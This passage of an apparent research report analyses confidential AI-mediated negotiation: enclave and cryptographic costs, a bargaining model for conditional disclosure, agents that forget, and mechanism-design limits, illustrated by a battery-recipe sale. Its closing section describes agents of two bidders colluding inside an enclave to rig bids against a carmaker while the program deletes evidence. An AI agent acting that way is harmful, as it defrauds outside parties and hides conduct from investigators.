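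*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems that run models in these ways and projects how long four of them would take per token with a 70-billion-parameter model. The last column is that time multiplied by 2,000, for a session of 2,000 output tokens.

| Method and system | Projected time per token | 2,000 tokens |
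|---|---|---|
| Multi-party computation, two parties and a dealer (SIGMA) | 115 seconds | 2.7 days |
| Multi-party computation, three parties (PUMA) | 27 minutes | 38 days |
| Homomorphic encryption combined with multi-party computation (BumbleBee) | 2.3 hours | 6 months |
| Homomorphic encryption, one query at a time (NEXUS) | 4 hours | 11 months |

Without protection, the same model takes tens of milliseconds per token, or a few minutes at most for the whole session, and an enclave adds little to that. The projections are rough because they extend tests on models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, and each system worked under its own assumptions. Das and colleagues found only one pair of systems, out of 1,891 possible pairs, whose published results they could compare directly.

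A company might well wait three days for advice on a €6 million purchase, so speed alone doesn't rule out SIGMA. Its 115-second runtime excludes the time needed to transfer about 1.4 terabytes of key material, which would take another 20 minutes over a fast local network. This material comes from a dealer, and each company must trust the dealer not to collude with the other company. Most of the 62 systems also assume that participants follow the protocol and only try to learn what they can from it. Two companies with millions at stake may break the protocol, and protecting against that adds overhead.

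Cryptographic protection also limits model size and input length in practice. Das and colleagues found that the largest model run under full cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters, a record that had stood since 2024. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation…* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports running an 8-billion-parameter model under homomorphic encryption on a single H100, with an input of 128 tokens. That input is about a paragraph long, while the documents behind a battery recipe could fill hundreds of pages.

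In return, the companies would get guarantees that *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security for hosted models, describes as the strongest of any method it covers. Multi-party computation also provides a form of flow governance, because nobody can use the shares for a new purpose unless enough of the other holders cooperate. It doesn't improve output privacy, because a manufacturer that learns the price of 6 from secret shares can still work out the seller's limit of 4.

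Obfuscation would come closest to replacing an enclave's hardware with mathematics. It turns a program into a version that gives the same answers but hides how it works. The seller could put the recipe and its price limit into a mediator program, obfuscate it, and send it to the manufacturer to run. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Obfuscation*, points out that an obfuscated program can't stop anyone from copying it. With enough copies, the manufacturer could search for the seller's lowest price, just as it could if a host kept resetting an enclave. Buterin suggests using a blockchain to keep track of what has already happened, which the program can't do itself.

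The more immediate difficulty is that nobody can obfuscate a program of this size. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) proposed a more efficient method but still described the field as "far from practical". The 2026 roadmap for PSE's *Machina iO*, a project to make obfuscation usable, aims for at least 64 bits, enough for eight characters of plain text.

### Proving properties without showing the recipe

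A zero-knowledge proof needs a single prover who knows all the inputs, so it can't combine the recipe with production data that the manufacturer keeps private. The seller could still use such proofs to answer questions about the recipe, for example by proving that a model both companies accept predicts at least 3,000 charging cycles for it.

Cryptographic proofs of inference are already feasible for small models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a run of Llama-2-7B and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. The paper's own method is much faster, and its check takes 12 milliseconds. But it works by revealing some of the model's internal values, which may expose part of a secret recipe the model has just read.

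Stephenson and colleagues object to proving selected properties at all. They imagine a buyer who wants a forklift and receives proof that the object for sale can lift 10,000 pounds on little petrol. The buyer pays and finds that it has bought an elephant, which needs forty gallons of water a day and regular care. The proof was sound, but the buyer had not thought to ask about water. In the battery sale, the manufacturer might ask about cycle life and energy density but not whether the additive corrodes its coating machines. An agent that reads the recipe inside an enclave can see what the additive is and then think to ask about corrosion.

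The objection is convincing against a fixed list of proofs but less so against cryptography in general, because a model that read the whole recipe under multi-party computation could notice the additive just as well. Stephenson and colleagues accept this for multi-party computation and obfuscation, which they class as ways of revealing everything. They class homomorphic encryption as a partial method, but a model could read a whole encrypted recipe too. The more serious obstacle for these methods is the amount of computation needed to run a capable model.

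An enclave also leaves part of the elephant problem unsolved, because the seller chooses which documents go in and can leave out the report on the corroded machines. The model of Stephenson and colleagues excludes this by assuming that the seller's agent can understate the invention's value but never overstate it. An agent that reads everything it receives is better protected than a buyer with a list of questions, provided it has the expertise to see the danger and the relevant facts are in the file. A warranty could cover some of what neither side thought to mention.

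Stephenson and colleagues also see a risk for the seller, since proof that something is possible can be valuable in itself. During the Second World War, news that the Manhattan Project had achieved a chain reaction would have helped rival programmes avoid dead ends. Similarly, if the seller proved that a cobalt-free battery lasts 3,000 cycles, the manufacturer's own chemists would know that the search was worth their time. An enclave that returns only "no deal" reveals less, but this helps the seller less than it seems to, because the seller has to say something about the battery to get the manufacturer to negotiate.

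### Trusted Capable Model Environments

Shumailov and colleagues call their version of a model as trusted third party a Trusted Capable Model Environment, and they set three conditions:

- The model must be stateless, which also prevents it from treating someone differently because of an earlier session.
- The parties must fix in advance how information may flow in and out, and must be able to verify that the agreed model, prompt and limits are in force.
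- The model must be trustworthy and capable enough for the task, by a standard that the parties accept.

An enclave is one way to meet the first two conditions. Shumailov and colleagues describe another to show that the idea doesn't require an enclave. The parties could build an open model into a chip and compare X-ray images of the chip with the blueprints. They would then put the chip in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, allow it to output only a number from 1 to 10, and cut the power after each use. The parties would then depend on the model's competence and the limits around it rather than on a mediator's honesty.

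The conditions match the guarantees of structured transparency fairly well, except for input verification. Limits on information flow support input and output privacy, and verification of the model and prompt supports output verification. A flow that nobody can change after the start is a strict form of flow governance. But nothing in the conditions helps the mediator tell whether the seller's test results are real.

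Shumailov and colleagues concede that their guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography. A cryptographic protocol comes with a proof that it computes an exactly defined function and reveals nothing else, if certain mathematical problems are hard. No such proof is possible for "judge whether this recipe suits this factory", because nobody can define that task exactly. The mathematical assumptions are also open to doubt. The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reports that some leading cryptographers became concerned after OpenAI released more than 300 mathematical results from an internal model. A breakthrough against today's encryption would also affect enclaves, which rely on it for attestation and to secure their channels.

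In their account, cryptography remains the better choice for small, well-defined problems. Their example is two companies that want to know how many customer age groups they both target. Each company writes its target groups as a row of ones and zeros, such as 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 for the two youngest of five. A small circuit compares the rows position by position and counts the matches. With garbled circuits, a form of two-party computation, one company encrypts the circuit and the other evaluates it without seeing the first company's row. The resources needed grow in proportion to the size of the circuit, so they are tiny here and probably less than a language model would need.

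Models can also be bad at exact tasks. Shumailov and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, a thousand random graphs with proposed colourings and asked whether any two connected points had the same colour. It was right 35% of the time and recognised only 14% of the valid colourings. Current models would do much better, but a few lines of ordinary code do this check without mistakes. Even Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote correct code for the check more often than it answered correctly.

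They therefore suggest combining the methods, using a model for the loosely defined part of a problem and cryptography for the exact part. In the battery sale, the model in the enclave could read the recipe and the production data and decide only whether they fit. The two companies could then use a garbled circuit, run on their own computers, to compare their price limits. Someone who broke into the enclave would get the recipe but neither company's price limit.

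## When does conditional disclosure make it rational to reveal a secret?

Even with a perfect enclave, the seller will submit its recipe only if it expects to earn more by doing so than by keeping the recipe secret. The manufacturer must also expect to gain. Stephenson and colleagues use a bargaining model to show when both conditions hold. Such a bargain is possible because an agent can commit to forgetting what it has seen, an ability that Schlegel and Sun examine.

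### What the seller earns without an enclave

In the model, the seller knows the invention's value, ω, and the buyer can learn it only from what the seller reveals. A seller who reveals nothing can still develop the invention alone and earn α₀ω, where α₀ is between 0 and 1. Suppose the battery recipe is worth €10 million if the manufacturer uses it, and α₀ is 0.4. Without a deal, the seller earns €4 million and the manufacturer earns nothing.

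The seller can reveal all of the recipe or only a part, whose value is ω̂. The buyer then pays a price P or uses what it has seen without paying.

| Buyer's choice | Seller receives | Buyer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Pay P | P + α₀(ω − ω̂) | ω̂ − P |
| Take it without paying | α₀(ω − ω̂) | ω̂ |

The buyer always saves P by taking what the seller reveals without paying, so it never pays. If the seller reveals a quarter of the recipe, the manufacturer gains €2.5 million and the seller's own earnings fall from €4 million to €3 million. Revealing more would reduce the seller's earnings further, so the seller reveals nothing. The companies therefore lose the extra €6 million that the recipe would have earned in the manufacturer's factories.

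This baseline is pessimistic for the seller because copying carries no penalty in the model. Where patents or non-disclosure agreements work reasonably well, the seller can get more than €4 million without an enclave, so an enclave adds less.

### How the enclave changes the bargain

Inside the enclave, the manufacturer's agent can read the whole recipe, but the manufacturer receives it only after a deal. The model assumes that the agents settle on the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule in game theory that picks the price at which the product of the two sides' gains is largest. The seller gains P − α₀ω compared with no deal, and the buyer gains ω − P. The agents therefore maximise:

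(P − α₀ω)(ω − P)

The maximum is where ω + α₀ω − 2P = 0. This gives P = θω, where θ = (1 + α₀)/2 is the seller's share of the value.

For the battery recipe, θ is 0.7 and the price is €7 million. The seller gets €3 million more than it could earn alone, and the manufacturer also gains €3 million. The product of their gains is 9 at this price, but 8 at €6 million or €8 million. A seller with a better alternative gets a higher price, but the two sides have less to share. If α₀ were 0.8, the price would be €9 million and each side would gain €1 million.

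The seller has no reason to hold anything back from its agent. If it withheld a part worth €2 million, the agents would bargain over the remaining €8 million and agree on €5.6 million. The seller could earn another €0.8 million from the withheld part, for a total of €6.4 million instead of €7 million.

Stephenson and colleagues' main theorem states that with loyal agents and a sufficiently secure enclave, full disclosure at the price θω is the only equilibrium outcome, and both sides strictly prefer it to having no enclave. "Sufficiently secure" means that the secret is not valuable enough to make breaking the enclave worthwhile. The strict preference also requires α₀ to be below 1, since otherwise the buyer adds nothing. The theorem does not cover the case in which each company stays away because it expects the other to.

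Any price between €4 million and €10 million leaves both companies better off, so disclosure would still be rational if one agent bargained harder and won more than half of the gain.

### Can the buyer's agent judge the value?

The theorem assumes that each agent is loyal to its principal, that the buyer's agent can work out what the invention is worth by inspecting it, and that both agents then agree on that value. In the battery sale, they would both have to arrive at €10 million. In practice, part of that value depends on the manufacturer's private costs, which it has a reason to misstate.

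Some early evidence suggests that language models can judge information by inspecting it. Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, built a simulated market in which models bought passages from 725 research papers to answer questions. The software erased any passage that a model read but did not buy. When the models could read the passages instead of only the titles, GPT-4 bought only the best passage about 17% more often, and Llama 2 about 18% more often. Today's models are far stronger, but judging whether a passage answers a question is much easier than pricing a battery recipe.

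The agent also can't inspect documents that the seller leaves out, such as the report on the corroded machines. Suppose the manufacturer's agent thinks a battery has a 10% chance of lasting ten years. One test result raises this to 40%, but a second lowers it to 20%. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) uses these probabilities to show that a seller can earn more by leaving out the second result. A buyer who pays according to how much the forecast changes will pay more for the first result alone than for both.

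One proposal is to let the buyer's agent buy further information about what it is inspecting before it decides. In the battery sale, a testing company's agent could join the session and comment on the first result for a fee. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that, on average, this procedure does at least as well as any other purchase procedure in the class they consider. Buying further information doesn't help if only the seller knows that the second test took place.

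### What happens when the agents make mistakes

Stephenson and colleagues next suppose the buyer's agent misses the right price by a random amount, with overpayment and underpayment equally likely. The buyer's budget caps any overpayment, and the seller's agent rejects any offer below its threshold, θω.

Their example sets θ at 0.6. Without a budget cap, the buyer's expected gain falls to zero when errors can be as large as 0.4 of the best possible invention's value. With a cap, it falls to zero at 0.6. The table applies their formulas to inventions worth between zero and €10 million, with a cap of €6 million, the correct price for a €10 million invention.

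| Largest error in either direction | Buyer's average gain without a cap | Buyer's average gain with a cap |
|---|---|---|
| None | €2.00 million | €2.00 million |
| €1 million | €0.75 million | €0.76 million |
| €2 million | €0.50 million | €0.56 million |
| €4 million | Zero | €0.22 million |
| €6 million | Loss of €0.50 million | Zero |

The cap helps mainly when errors are large, and it helps less when the seller's share is higher. At the battery seller's share of 0.7, the buyer's gain falls to zero when errors reach €3 million without a cap, or about €3.6 million with one.

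Stephenson and colleagues' calculation doesn't support their conclusion that the budget and the threshold preserve most of the gains from trade. Half of all errors are underpayments, and the seller's agent rejects all of these, so even tiny errors prevent half the deals. In the battery sale, the agent would turn down €6.9 million and leave the seller with €4 million. The calculation does support the weaker claim that, with moderate errors, the buyer still does better on average than without an enclave.

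Much of this loss comes from allowing only one offer. Real agents could make counter-offers, or the buyer's agent could add a margin to each offer. If errors never exceeded €0.5 million, adding that amount to every offer would end the rejections and raise the buyer's average gain from about €0.9 million to €1.5 million. The seller could also lower its threshold to just above €4 million. But if the manufacturer guessed this, it would tell its agent to offer little more than that.

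A budget can also be a bargaining tactic. If the manufacturer gives its agent only €5 million, the agent cannot pay €7 million however good the recipe is, and the seller may settle for €5 million rather than lose the deal. Stephenson and colleagues suggest that the seller could respond by revealing less or by insisting on seeing the budget first. With this tactic, the manufacturer also loses every deal with a seller who could earn more than €5 million alone.

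The error model assumes that mistakes average out to zero and don't grow with the complexity of the invention. But the language models in the experiment by Rahaman and colleagues had consistent biases. The order of the options influenced all of them, and Llama 2 tended to avoid cheap passages. A principal who knows about a bias can correct for it, for example by telling an agent that overpays to offer less, but the principal would first have to test the agent on inventions of known value.

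### Committing to forget

The bargain works because the manufacturer's agent forgets the recipe if the negotiation fails. Schlegel and Sun treat such forgetting as a commitment that could be useful in many other games. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, an earlier theoretical paper, similarly argues that agents who are better able to make commitments and share private information can reach more efficient outcomes.

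Game theorists describe what a player knows with information sets, which are groups of situations that the player cannot tell apart when it has to act. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a player has perfect recall if, at every information set, it can reconstruct all its earlier choices and the information sets it has passed through. A player who forgets something relevant has imperfect recall. The paper describes the NDAI proposal as handing a decision to an agent with imperfect recall.

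Schlegel and Sun represent the commitment as a pill, X, that removes chosen memories. Suppose one player picks A or B, and a second player sees the choice before acting. The second player has two information sets, one for A and one for B. If the second player takes the pill, these merge into one, and the player must act without knowing whether the first player picked A or B. The second player remembers taking the pill, and the other players see it happen. The forgotten memories cannot be recovered.

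Their example of an information sale is an American agent in Moscow who wants to sell the KGB a list of US agents. The sale works as follows:

1. The KGB pays through an intermediary and keeps the seller in custody while it checks the names.
2. If it likes the list, the seller keeps the money and leaves.
3. If it doesn't, its officers take the pill, the seller returns the money, and the KGB releases the seller.

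In the formal version, a buyer has to choose between actions A and B, and the world can be in one of four states. A is better in the first state and B in the second. In the last two, the choice makes no difference to the buyer, although someone else might pay to know which state it is. Without the pill, the buyer could look at the information, refuse to pay, and still choose correctly. With the pill, a buyer who refuses forgets the information and has to guess, so it is worth paying a reasonable price in the first two states. In the last two, the buyer declines and forgets, and the seller can still sell the information to someone else.

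The KGB could also make the seller take the pill, so that the seller couldn't sell the list again. An enclave can't prevent resale this way. It can delete what an agent learned during the session, but the battery seller keeps the recipe in its laboratory. A manufacturer that wants exclusive use of the recipe still needs a contract.

### Bargaining without a reputation

Forgetting can also help someone who has no secret to sell. In another example from Schlegel and Sun, a carpet seller asks $10,000 for a carpet he values at $2,000. The buyer would pay up to $12,000 but offers $4,000. Each thinks there is a probability π that the other is stubborn and will never change their price, so each pretends to be stubborn and waits for the other to give in.

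A rational buyer who gives in pays $10,000 and gains $2,000. If the seller gives in first, the buyer gains $8,000, so waiting might bring an extra $6,000. But waiting delays the $2,000 the buyer could have now, which costs β × $2,000 per day, where β measures impatience. The expected gain from waiting equals this cost when the seller's chance of giving in is β/3 per day, and the same calculation applies to the seller. Every rational player has given in by the time T = −3 ln(π)/β. With β at 0.1 and π at 5%, that is about 90 days. On average, each gains only the $2,000 it could have had by giving in at the start, although an immediate deal would create $10,000 of value.

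Now suppose the buyer takes a pill that makes him keep forgetting how long he has been bargaining, so he keeps offering $4,000 however long the seller waits. The seller sees that he has taken the pill and accepts at once. The buyer now gains $8,000 and the seller $2,000, which is no less than the seller expected before.

A company could build such an agent by starting it afresh each round with no record of earlier rounds. The other side would need to be able to verify this, and to know that the company couldn't step in and replace the agent. Schlegel and Sun work out this outcome only for the case where the carpet seller has no pill. If both agents could forget, both might refuse to move.

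Forgetting doesn't always increase the total gain. In another of the paper's examples, a shop serves the same customer on two days, and the customer values the product at some amount between 0 and 1. If the shop remembers purchases, the customer may decline to buy on the first day to avoid a higher price on the second, and the shop earns an average of 0.45 over the two days. If it forgets, it charges 0.5 each day and earns an average of 0.50. But the customer's average gain falls from 0.325 to 0.25, so the total gain falls from 0.775 to 0.75.

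### What walking away reveals

An agent that forgets everything it read can still reveal something by walking away, because its principal sees the decision. In the information-sale example, the buyer remembers taking the pill, which it would have done only in the last two states, so it can rule out the first two. This does no harm here, because the buyer doesn't care which action it takes in those states. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh make the same distinction in their design, where the agent forgets the information it was offered but not its own actions.

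This problem does not arise in the basic NDAI model because error-free agents with adequate budgets always reach a deal. With random errors, half the sessions fail regardless of the invention's value, so a failure reveals nothing about that value. A failure can be informative, however, if the budget is too small. Suppose the manufacturer gives its agent €5 million and the seller's agent insists on 70% of the recipe's value. If neither agent makes mistakes, they fail to agree only when the recipe is worth more than about €7.1 million. The manufacturer can then infer from a failed negotiation that the recipe is unusually good and that similar research may be worth funding.

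A manufacturer could also deliberately use its agent's decision to learn about the recipe. It can write the agent's instructions privately, so it could tell the agent to walk away if the recipe contains manganese and to buy otherwise. If the program releases only "deal" or "no deal", a session can reveal at most one bit this way, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. That is far too little to copy a recipe, but it might tell a chemist which of two additives to investigate. The manufacturer would miss the chance to buy a useful recipe whenever the agent walked away from one.

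Simply taking part can reveal information. Schlegel and Sun note that a company's share price can jump when investors learn that a larger company wants to buy it, before anyone has negotiated. Outsiders can also learn from a refusal. Tewolde and colleagues describe a medical AI system that looks for blood donors and deletes what it learned about unsuitable candidates. Someone who knew that the system had turned a candidate down might still suspect an illness.

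The enclave's program could make refusals harder to interpret by rejecting some good deals at random. Suppose 30% of recipes suit the manufacturer and its agent always recognises them. If the program never rejects a good deal, "no deal" means the recipe is unsuitable. If it randomly rejects a fifth of good deals, there is an 8% chance after "no deal" that the recipe was suitable. For a recipe like the seller's, where a deal creates €6 million of value, these random rejections would cost the two companies €1.2 million on average.

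## Which incentive problems remain if the mediator leaks nothing?

Even if the enclave is perfect and the release rule reveals nothing, the companies may have reasons to lie to the mediator. The earlier program set a price of €6 million, halfway between the seller's limit of €4 million and the manufacturer's limit of €8 million. If the seller reported €5 million instead, the price would rise to €6.5 million, and the manufacturer would pay the extra €500,000 without ever seeing the false report. The seller's only risk is that the manufacturer's limit is between €4 million and €5 million, in which case the seller would lose the sale by lying.

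### Making honesty and obedience worthwhile

A mediator's rule is incentive-compatible if each party does best by reporting truthfully when it expects the others to do the same. This depends on how the rule turns reports into outcomes, so a rule can still reward lying even if the mediator keeps every report secret.

Some mediators also recommend actions that the parties must carry out themselves, such as building a pilot plant. Roger Myerson and Françoise Forges developed the relevant concept, communication equilibrium, in the 1980s. *Sequential Equilibria in Games with Communication* describes the players in such an equilibrium as "sincere and obedient". No player can gain by lying, ignoring the recommendation, or lying first and then deciding whether to obey. An enclave can exchange the recipe and the money without relying on the parties' obedience, but it can't make the manufacturer build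 a plant.

The revelation principle makes it possible to study every kind of negotiation at once. As Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) explain in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, a mediator could ask both sides for their true limits, work out what each would have done in some bargaining game, and carry out the result. If a party could gain by lying to this mediator, it could also have gained by playing the original game differently. So a mediator can get honest reports and still reproduce any result that bargaining can reach in equilibrium, including the original game's failures.

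### Why some good deals still fail

Myerson and Satterthwaite used this principle to prove that some worthwhile sales must fail. Their theorem covers one seller and one buyer who each know their own value for an object but not the other's. The two values are independent, and their possible ranges overlap. Under these conditions, no rule that is incentive-compatible, voluntary and free of outside subsidy can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the object more.

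In their worked case, the seller's cost c (what it gives up by selling) and the buyer's value v are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A sale is worthwhile half the time, and in those cases v exceeds c by 1/3 on average. The average gain over all pairs is therefore 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. If 1 stands for €10 million in the battery sale, that is about €1.67 million.

The mediator could achieve all these sales by paying the seller v and charging the buyer c. Each side's report would then affect whether a sale takes place but not the price that side gets, so neither could gain by lying. But the mediator would lose v − c on every sale, for an expected loss of 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no smaller subsidy would be enough, so an outsider would have to contribute as much value as the sales create.

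Without a subsidy, a rule must satisfy the following condition, where p is the probability that it produces a sale for a given v and c:

E[(v − c − 1/2) × p] ≥ 0

In other words, the average gap in completed sales must be at least 1/2. Allowing every worthwhile sale gives an average of only 1/3, so the best rule gives up the sales that create the least value. It allows a sale only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4:

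- The chance of a sale is 1/2 × (3/4)² = 9/32.
- The average gap in completed sales is 1/4 + (1/3 × 3/4) = 1/2.
- The average gain is 9/32 × 1/2 = 9/64, about 84% of 1/6.

The halfway price does equally well, despite the lies. Chatterjee and Samuelson had already found an equilibrium for that game, in which the seller asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 and the buyer offers 2v/3 + 1/12. A battery seller with a cost of €4 million would ask for €5.17 million, and a manufacturer with a value of €6 million would offer €4.83 million. They would not trade, although a sale would create €2 million of value. In this case, a mediator that obtained honest limits could do no better than sealed bids settled at the halfway price.

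Trying again after "no deal" can't get the companies above 9/64 either, because the theorem applies whatever the rules of the bargaining game, and several sessions are just a longer game. A seller that expects a second session also has more reason to hold out in the first.

Myerson and Satterthwaite also consider a profit-maximising broker who controls the only channel between the two sides. This broker would allow even fewer sales, so there is reason for caution about a mediation company that sets its own fees. The table applies the results to the battery sale.

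| Rule | Gap needed for a sale | Chance of a sale | Average gain from trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile sale, with a subsidy | Any | 50% | €1.67 million |
| Best rule without a subsidy | €2.5 million | 28% | €1.41 million |
| Profit-maximising broker | €5 million | 12.5% | €0.83 million |

The problem disappears if the range of the seller's possible costs doesn't overlap with the range of the manufacturer's possible values. For example, if everyone knows that the seller's cost is below €5 million and the manufacturer's value is above that amount, a fixed price of €5 million always produces a sale.

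### Why the NDAI theorem does not contradict this

The model of Stephenson and colleagues avoids the problem because the buyer's agent reads the invention and learns its value, ω. Both sides also know α₀, the share of that value that the seller could earn alone, so the agent can work out the seller's cost, α₀ω, and neither side has anything left to lie about. A sale is always worthwhile because α₀ω is less than ω.

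The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem becomes relevant again when some information can't be inspected. Inspecting the recipe doesn't reveal how soon the seller will run out of money or how much the manufacturer would save by using it. If either fact could determine whether a sale is worthwhile, some good deals may fail even with perfect agents and a perfect enclave.

A mediator may do better if the parties don't know at the start what a settlement is worth to them. In *Shuttle Diplomacy*, Gottardi and Mezzetti (2024) model a mediator who meets each side privately, helps it gradually discover that value, and proposes terms along the way. They find that this procedure can always lead to an efficient settlement, while a one-step procedure can't. An enclave could suit this approach, since the manufacturer's agent learns what the recipe is worth only by reading it there. The advantage would shrink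 if the manufacturer already had a good estimate.

### When a mediator adds nothing to direct talks

Fey and Ramsay's *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (2010) reaches a more pessimistic result for international disputes. In its example, two countries want the same territory, and country 1 makes a single offer that country 2 can accept or answer with war. War would cost country 1 a tenth of the territory's value and country 2 either a tenth or a half, with equal probability. Only country 2 knows which.

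Suppose each country has an even chance of winning. Country 1 could demand 60% of the territory, which country 2 would always accept, or all of it, which country 2 would accept only if its costs of war were high. Demanding everything gives country 1 an average payoff of 0.7 instead of 0.6, so it does that, and war follows half the time.

A mediator could prevent the war by learning country 2's costs and telling country 1. But a high-cost country 2 would lie to the mediator, because it would get nothing if it told the truth and keep 40% of the territory if it claimed low costs. If the mediator kept the answer secret, country 2 could safely be honest, but country 1 would learn nothing and still demand everything. A battery seller short of cash has the same reason to hide the shortage from a mediator that might use it to propose a lower price.

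Fey and Ramsay extend this to a broad class of disputes in which each country has private information only about its own costs. If the mediator has no independent information, can't verify claims and can't enforce a settlement, it can achieve only what the countries could achieve by talking directly. In the proof, the countries replace the mediator by each announcing its costs and a random number, and the combined numbers select an outcome. If either country departs from that outcome, both reject the settlement, even if they would prefer it to war. Real countries may not carry out this threat, so a mediator could be more useful in practice than the theorem suggests.

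Fey and Ramsay also reanalysed data on 688 disputes between 1937 and 1984. Mediators who only passed on information had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended, while more active mediation helped. A study by Savun, which they cite, put the predicted chance of success at about 40% for mediators with a lot of independent information and 1% for those with none. These findings are correlations, and mediators don't choose their disputes at random. But the findings are a reason to give a mediator evidence it can check, in addition to what the parties tell it.

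Confidentiality can help when one side's secret also affects what the other side would get from a fight. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) studies a mediator who collects private reports about each side's strength. *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) gives the best program for a version in which each side is equally likely to be strong or weak. In this version, war reduces a prize of 100 to 70. A strong side gets all 70 against a weak one, and equally matched sides get 35 each.

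| Reports | Mediator's program |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Recommends 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | Recommends 70–30 for the strong side with probability 5/8, otherwise 50–50 |
| Both strong | Recommends 50–50 with probability 1/2, otherwise walks away and war follows |

Because the mediator is willing to walk away, a weak side expects 43.75 whether it tells the truth or claims to be strong, so it has no reason to lie. A strong side that receives a 50–50 recommendation can't tell whether its opponent is weak, and it expects 50 from fighting, so it has no reason to refuse. If it knew the opponent was weak, it would expect 70 from fighting and would refuse. With honest reports, peace follows 87.5% of the time, more than direct talks can achieve.

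An enclave could run this program and prove that it would walk away. But in a commercial negotiation, the companies could call each other afterwards, which weakens the threat. Confidential mediation has more to offer when the secret is whether the recipe works than when it is a price limit. Whether the recipe works affects both companies, so it resembles strength in a war, while a price limit resembles a cost of war.

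### A rule that the operator can't quietly change

Theories of incentive-compatible rules usually assume that the mediator follows them. Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, ask when an auctioneer would want to follow the rules. Their auctioneer talks to each bidder privately and can cheat as long as everything each bidder sees has an "innocent explanation". In a second-price auction, the invented bid described earlier passes this test because someone might really have made it. Akbarpour and Li quote a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging an elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was considerably lower.

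The same problem affects a broker with one buyer and one seller. The seller names a price, and the broker is supposed to pass it on and take a 10% commission. Instead, the broker can quote the buyer a higher price and keep the difference.

Akbarpour and Li call a mechanism credible if the auctioneer has nothing to gain from undetectable cheating. They show that an auction that maximises revenue in their setting can have at most two of three properties: being credible, taking all bids in one round, and making honest bidding the best strategy whatever other bidders do. A first-price sealed-bid auction lacks the last property, an ascending auction takes many rounds, and a second-price sealed-bid auction is not credible.

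An enclave avoids this choice by removing the auctioneer's freedom to cheat. Bidders can check that the program charges the second-highest bid, and the operator can't alter the calculation or read the bids. *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments* (2025) describes research on getting the same result with cryptography and public ledgers. In a private sale, an enclave may help incentives most by letting the parties use good rules that they couldn't trust an ordinary broker to follow, though it doesn't fix a bad rule.

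The operator can still cheat from outside the program. For example, it could bid under a false name, and attestation wouldn't show who placed the bid. *From PBS to ePBS* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar limit in auctions for the right to build the next block of transactions on Ethereum. Under a planned change, the seller of that right, called the proposer, could look at early bids, delay, and show some of them to rivals to push up the price. Bidders who expect this may hide their interest by bidding zero at first. In one example, this reduces the proposer's revenue from 1/3 to 1/4.

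Liu and colleagues propose an enclave that binds the proposer to an announced rule for when to stop and what to reveal. In their calculations, this raises revenue by about 25 to 27% over an ordinary first-price auction. But the proposer may keep a copy of its signing key and accept a bid outside the enclave, and bidders can still misreport their values. Similarly, the battery companies couldn't guarantee a promise to hold only one session, because the program can't stop them from starting another elsewhere.

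### Refusing to enter

A company that refuses mediation may reveal something by refusing. Suppose recipes are worth between zero and €10 million, and the manufacturer assumes that a seller who refuses an inspection has an average recipe, worth €5 million. Sellers with better recipes will then allow inspection. The average among the rest falls to €2.5 million, so sellers whose recipes are worth more than that now have a reason to allow it too. This continues until only the sellers of worthless recipes refuse.

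Economists call this unravelling. Schlegel and Sun point out that the classic results assume nobody can take back a disclosure, so deletion after a failed session may change those results. Sellers may also refuse because they distrust the hardware, so a refusal is less informative. But where most sellers accept inspection, the others are less free to refuse than they appear. A company could limit the damage by adopting a general policy on mediation before it has a particular secret to protect.

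### Bargaining before the session begins

The manufacturer can give its agent a small budget to force down the price. Stephenson and colleagues note that whether this pays depends on how recipe values are distributed and how much sellers can earn alone. Suppose again that recipes are worth up to €10 million, and that sellers can earn 40% of a recipe's value alone and accept any price at least that high.

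| Budget | Manufacturer's average gain | Deals lost |
|---|---|---|
| €7 million or more | €1.50 million | None |
| €4 million | €2.14 million | None |
| €3 million | €1.21 million | Recipes worth more than €7.5 million |

The manufacturer does best with a budget of €4 million, the most that any seller could earn alone. The seller can respond with a high minimum price, and if both companies set strict limits, they may lose a deal that would have benefited both. An enclave can make this worse by proving to the other side that an agent's limit is fixed and that its principal can't intervene, which gives each company a reason to commit first. The companies could agree on a program that sets the price by a neutral rule and requires a deposit large enough to cover that price.

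The seller and the manufacturer may also disagree about which rule the program should apply. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's worked case, the best rule gives each side an average gain of about €0.70 million. If the seller could instead name a single take-it-or-leave-it price, the average gains would be €0.83 million for the seller and €0.42 million for the manufacturer. The seller would prefer a program that let it do this, even though the total gain would fall from €1.41 million to €1.25 million. The manufacturer would prefer one that let it name the price. Arguing for a particular program can also reveal a company's position, since a seller in urgent need of cash would favour one that rarely ends in "no deal". An industry body could avoid some of these problems by publishing a standard program before anyone has a particular sale in mind.

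### Collusion against outsiders

A confidential mediator can also help its users harm someone else. For example, if two battery makers were bidding for a carmaker's contract, their agents could compare costs inside an enclave, choose a winner and agree on two high bids. The carmaker would see two ordinary offers, and the program would delete the discussion that investigators might have used as evidence.

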